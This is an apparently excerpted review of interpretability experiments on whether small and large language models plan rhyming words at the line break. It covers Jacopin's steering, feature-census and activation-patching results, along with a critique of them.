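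When the first line is "The soldier marched into the night," the Jacobian lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers measured how strongly each vector pointed along the directions for "fight" and "light", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

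A plan for the sound alone can't explain this, because "fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night". The swap is much narrower than a patch of the whole vector, so it is less likely to introduce a new topic. It also changed a word before the rhyme, which is evidence of backward planning. However, this is a single couplet, and because the researchers made the swap at every position, the result doesn't show that the model stored "fight" at the newline.

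The lens also can't show whether the unit is a word or a concept. Its output is always a token because it has one direction per token, but the same directions behave like concepts elsewhere in the study. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, replacing the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". The direction labelled "light" may also represent light in general, which would fit "morning" equally well.

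The full list of tokens at the newline could be more informative than the top token alone. "Fight", "light" and "bright" near the top would suggest that the model had planned a rhyme sound. "Fight", "battle" and "war" would suggest a concept, and "fight" far ahead of the other words in both groups would suggest a specific word.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model can represent a word without using it for the current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to continue the passage or answer a question about its language. Replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" made the model name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

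In another experiment, the researchers used questions with an unstated intermediate step. They built a probe direction for the missing concept, such as China, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split this direction into a part made up of lens directions, which carried about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part for that of another concept changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens directions fixed.

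Most of the information that identified the concept in the activations therefore had little effect of its own on the answer. A probe trained only for accuracy can rely on any of that information. If the same is true of rhyme, the newline probes in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B could be accurate because they rely on information that the models don't use to choose the rhyme.

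## Attempts to find planned words in small open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have to look for planned words in models whose weights are public. Jacopin did this in *Planning or Improvisation?*, a preprint from September 2026. He used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and ran everything on one consumer graphics card.

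He splits the Haiku result into three claims and tests each one:

- Steering changes the rhyme at only one position.
- That position is the newline before the line.
- The newline stores a plan for the rhyming word.

A model that improvises could still satisfy the first claim, because steering it just before the rhyme would directly change which word it outputs. So evidence of planning has to come from the other two claims.

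### The position where steering works

In one of the test poems, the third line is "She wandered in the dark about" and the fourth is "And found a hidden passage", without its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" as the next word rose to 48 per cent when he intervened at the last token of the prompt, but stayed at about 5 in 100 million for every other position.

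Jacopin repeated this for seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. In each, steering had an effect at a single position, which was the last token in six cases and the token before it in the other. The injected word's probability reached 85 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B, but stayed below 1 per cent in the five Qwen3 combinations, too low to change what the model writes. He also reanalysed 444 pairs of prompt and injected word in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Steering had a clear effect in 247 of them, and the effect was always strongest at the last token.

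The first claim holds in these models, but the second does not. In Haiku, steering at the newline changed the ending even when the rest of the line was fixed, but in these models steering there had no effect.

Even the first claim may have little to do with rhyme. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found regions of a dead fish's brain that predicted social emotions. The paper warns that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and argues for testing findings against explicit alternatives.

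As a control, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer and checked where each one promoted its top token. All ten did so at the last position in Gemma, as did nine in Llama and six in Qwen3-0.6B. The last position is therefore simply where almost any feature has the most influence on the next word.

In Gemma and Llama, the chosen features had a much larger effect than random ones. They raised their own tokens to 48 and 85 per cent, while no random feature raised its own token above 0.3 per cent. In Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen feature beat the best random one by only a factor of four. The large effect disappeared when Jacopin gave Gemma random weights or shuffled its trained ones.

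### A census of features at the newline

Steering with the wrong features could miss a plan, so Jacopin also listed every feature active at the newlines, at two positions in the middle of a line, and at the last token. He counted a feature as a possible plan if the 20 tokens it promoted most included at least two words from the rhyme group, or if its decoder vector was close enough to the target word's vector.

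In Gemma, none of the features active at the newlines met this test, compared with 0.28 per cent of those active in the middle of a line. In Llama, 1.02 per cent met it at the newlines and 2.06 per cent in the middle of a line. The difference in Gemma amounts to only one or two features, since the 0.28 per cent covers two positions with between 179 and 390 active features each.

In Jacopin's table, the rate at the newline exceeds the rate in the middle of a line for three of the five Qwen3 combinations, although he writes that it never does. The largest gap is 0.76 against 0.69 per cent. Such a small gap is hardly a concentration of rhyme features, but he examined only one prompt for each combination.

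The combination with that gap, on Qwen3-1.7B, is also the only one in which features he had chosen to suppress were active at a newline. Steering them there had no effect, but this is weak evidence against a plan because steering barely worked anywhere in that combination. Even at the best position, the injected word's probability stayed below one in a million.

The census can also miss a plan altogether because, like the decoder scan, it judges features only by the tokens they promote next.

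### The correction to the earlier paper

Jacopin had reported a different result in April 2026, when his paper *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* presented the spike at the last prompt token as a replication of Haiku's "planning site". A note added in July withdraws part of this claim. The experiments had reproduced an effect at a single position, but not at the newline, and the note calls the last token a "commitment site".

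The note also corrects an error in the code. A CLT's encoder is designed to take the vector that enters an MLP layer, but one analysis gave it the vector after the layer had added its output. At the last token, three rhyme features in Gemma had activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 on the wrong input, but exactly zero on the correct one.

Jacopin determined which input was correct by checking how well the CLT reconstructed the MLP output from each. At layer 25, the vector from before the layer gave a close match, while the one from after it did worse than predicting zero. The error did not affect the steering results, which use only the decoder. It matters for the third claim because it had made the model appear to represent a rhyme where no features for that rhyme were active.

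The earlier paper also reported that six other methods, including activation patching, had failed to reveal planning in Gemma, and concluded that only CLTs could do so. The July note limits this conclusion to the methods tested. The comparison was also uneven, because the six methods had to make the target word the model's most likely choice, while CLT steering only had to raise its probability. If Gemma doesn't plan its rhymes, the six methods also had no planning to find.

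### Steering the newline while the model writes a line

Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline after the third line, steered the model at that point, and let it write the whole fourth line, because a prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model little to plan. The experiment used up to four prompts for each of four combinations and produced 8,640 lines, including those written without steering.

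In Gemma, with the 426,000-feature CLT, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 lines. Without steering, it never opened a line. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". In Llama, the injected word "that" opened 470 of 540 lines.

Steering also seemed to change some rhymes. In Gemma, the number of lines that ended in the injected word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38. Jacopin had chosen this measure in advance, but it can include rhymes that weren't planned, because a line that begins with "around" may repeat the word at the end or echo it with "found". He therefore recounted the lines under stricter rules, two of which appear below.

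| What counts as a new rhyme in Gemma | No steering | Steering at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Any ending in the "around" group | 21 of 720 | 38 of 720 |
| The same, except "around" itself | 17 of 720 | 23 of 720 |
| The same, in lines that don't contain "around" | 17 of 720 | 0 of 720 |

The original increase had a p-value of 0.03. Without the lines that end in "around" itself, the difference is consistent with chance (p = 0.42). Under the strictest rule, steering seems to reduce the number of new rhymes.

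Jacopin concludes from this fall that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself, but the figures don't support that. Only the 17 steered lines that lacked "around" could count under the last rule. At the unsteered rate, fewer than one of them would be expected to end in the "around" group. The recount removes the evidence that steering redirected the rhyme but doesn't show an effect in the opposite direction.

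The experiment could have detected a fairly small effect. In this Gemma test, the new rhyme ended about 3 per cent of lines without steering, and a rise to about 6 per cent with steering would have been detectable. In Llama, the new rhyme would have been detectable at about 2 per cent of steered lines. Both thresholds are far below the 70 per cent of lines that ended in the injected word in Haiku.

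#### Why the injected features were unlikely to act as plans

The steering test has two weaknesses. A model that has just opened a line with "around" is less likely to end it with the same word. Also, if the injected feature had created a plan, writing the word immediately might have fulfilled it.

The features also came from late layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the "around" feature is in the fourth from last, so only three layers of attention heads could carry its effect to later positions. In Llama, only one layer could carry the effect of "that". In the test with Gemma's larger CLT (2.5 million features), Jacopin injected "can", whose feature is in the last layer. No attention heads follow that layer, so injecting the feature at the newline could change only the next word.

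The result with "can" therefore gives no evidence about whether Gemma would follow a planned word. By contrast, steering at the newline worked in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B, where many later heads can still use the steered signal. Jacopin also injected one feature from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with nine layers of attention after it. This injection also worked best at the last token, but raised the probability of its word to only 0.04 per cent.

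### Replacing the newline's whole state

Activation patching avoids these problems because it doesn't need features. Jacopin used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied the newline's vectors at every layer from one poem into the other, then let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the experiment could detect a rate of 1.4 per cent. Gemma kept the original rhyme in about 30 per cent of lines with or without the patch. Even a perfect transfer could have produced the new rhyme in at most about 30 per cent of lines, since the model doesn't rhyme more often than that on these poems.

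The newline did contain information about the changed word. The vectors from the two poems differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, and the fourth line began with the word that ended the other poem's third line 33 times instead of 4. The information affected the next word but had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

This result is the study's strongest evidence against a plan at the newline, because the patch would have detected a word, a sound or a concept in any format. But the patch leaves the original rhyme word in place, so it could miss a plan stored at the newline if Gemma gave more weight to the rhyme word itself.

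As a control, Jacopin also patched between poems whose third lines ended in different words from the same rhyme family. He checked only whether the lines still rhymed, and most did. Counting the exact last words of those 420 lines would show whether the information at the newline favored a particular word.

Jacopin couldn't run the patching test on Llama 3.2 1B, which rhymed in at most 8 per cent of lines on this kind of poem. Ma and Rui had more success with their own couplets. When they replaced the newline's vectors at every layer, the new rhyme appeared in 2 per cent of lines in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and in Qwen3-1.7B, and in 1 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. When they replaced the first rhyme word's vectors instead, the new rhyme appeared in 59 per cent of lines in Llama, 15 per cent in Qwen and 37 per cent in Gemma.

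These small models can therefore continue a rhyme, but they depend on the rhyme word, not the newline. Qwen3-0.6B is an exception because it rhymes so poorly that failing to find a plan in it is hardly informative.

### Word features and rhyme-group features

Jacopin tested two sizes of CLT on Gemma, partly to see whether he had been steering with the wrong unit. He uses the smaller one for rhyme groups and the larger one for single words. Steering at the newline did not redirect the rhyme with either.

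Jacopin has tested two sets of word features rather than two different units, and has not injected a sound shared by a whole rhyme family. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* names each feature in the smaller CLT by a single word, such as "found", "ground" or "around", and then uses a pronouncing dictionary to group the words by rhyme. Any list of common English words would contain some rhyming groups. The "around" feature also behaved like a word feature, since it made Gemma write "around" and not a mixture of rhyming words.

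Jacopin's comparisons on Qwen3-0.6B don't show which unit the model plans with either. A word-specific feature had an effect orders of magnitude larger than a broader feature's for one rhyme, but a smaller effect for another. Jacopin measured both effects just before the output, so they show how well a decoder vector can make the model output one word, which depends on the dictionary and the feature chosen.

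A decoder scan favours features that promote a word as the next output, so a closer test would use features that also respond when the model reads that word, as Haiku's planned-word features do. The experimenter would take these features from a small model's middle layers and inject them at the newline.

Tracing back from a completed rhyme would be better still. Jacopin writes that no tools exist for computing feature circuits with these CLTs on consumer hardware, but this appears to be wrong for at least some of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open software library for computing such circuits, lists his two Gemma CLTs and his Llama CLT as supported. According to its documentation, Gemma-2 2B can run on a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than Jacopin's has.

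*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the library's support for CLTs in August 2025. Hansen writes that the library also works with the BlueLightAI transcoders for Qwen3, the model family Jacopin used. Long prompts and the largest CLT might still exceed a consumer GPU's memory. Nobody appears to have published the result of tracing a rhyme through these CLTs.

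### Too small, hidden from the transcoder, or improvising

Jacopin considers three explanations for his results. The models may be too small to plan a rhyme at the newline, they may plan in a form that the transcoders don't reveal, or they may improvise.

Model size probably matters. Steering worked better in the larger Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, and when Maar and colleagues steered at the newline, it worked in Gemma 2 9B but not in smaller Gemma 2 models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline for rhyme either.

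Jacopin's earlier paper suggests that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters, because Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and rhymes more reliably than Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16. He treats this as a hypothesis from only two models, which also differ in their training. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain which models use the newline.

The patching results make a hidden plan at the newline unlikely in Gemma 2 2B. Ma and Rui's results suggest the same for the other models Jacopin tested, though the result for Qwen3-0.6B is less certain because it rhymes poorly. Their patches at the opening words of the second line did not produce the new rhyme in any model, so the models don't seem to hold a plan there either.

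Improvisation is then the simplest explanation. An earlier version of the preprint presented it as a finding, but after reviewers objected, Jacopin now calls it an inference from absence. Nainani and colleagues independently reached the same working hypothesis for Gemma-2 2B on the carrot couplet. The same model seemed to plan in some of its Python code, so a model of this size may plan in some tasks even if it improvises rhymes.

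None of these tests rules out planning over a short distance. Jacopin patched at the newline, and Ma and Rui patched at the start of the line, so their patches would not detect a plan that formed only two or three words before the rhyme.
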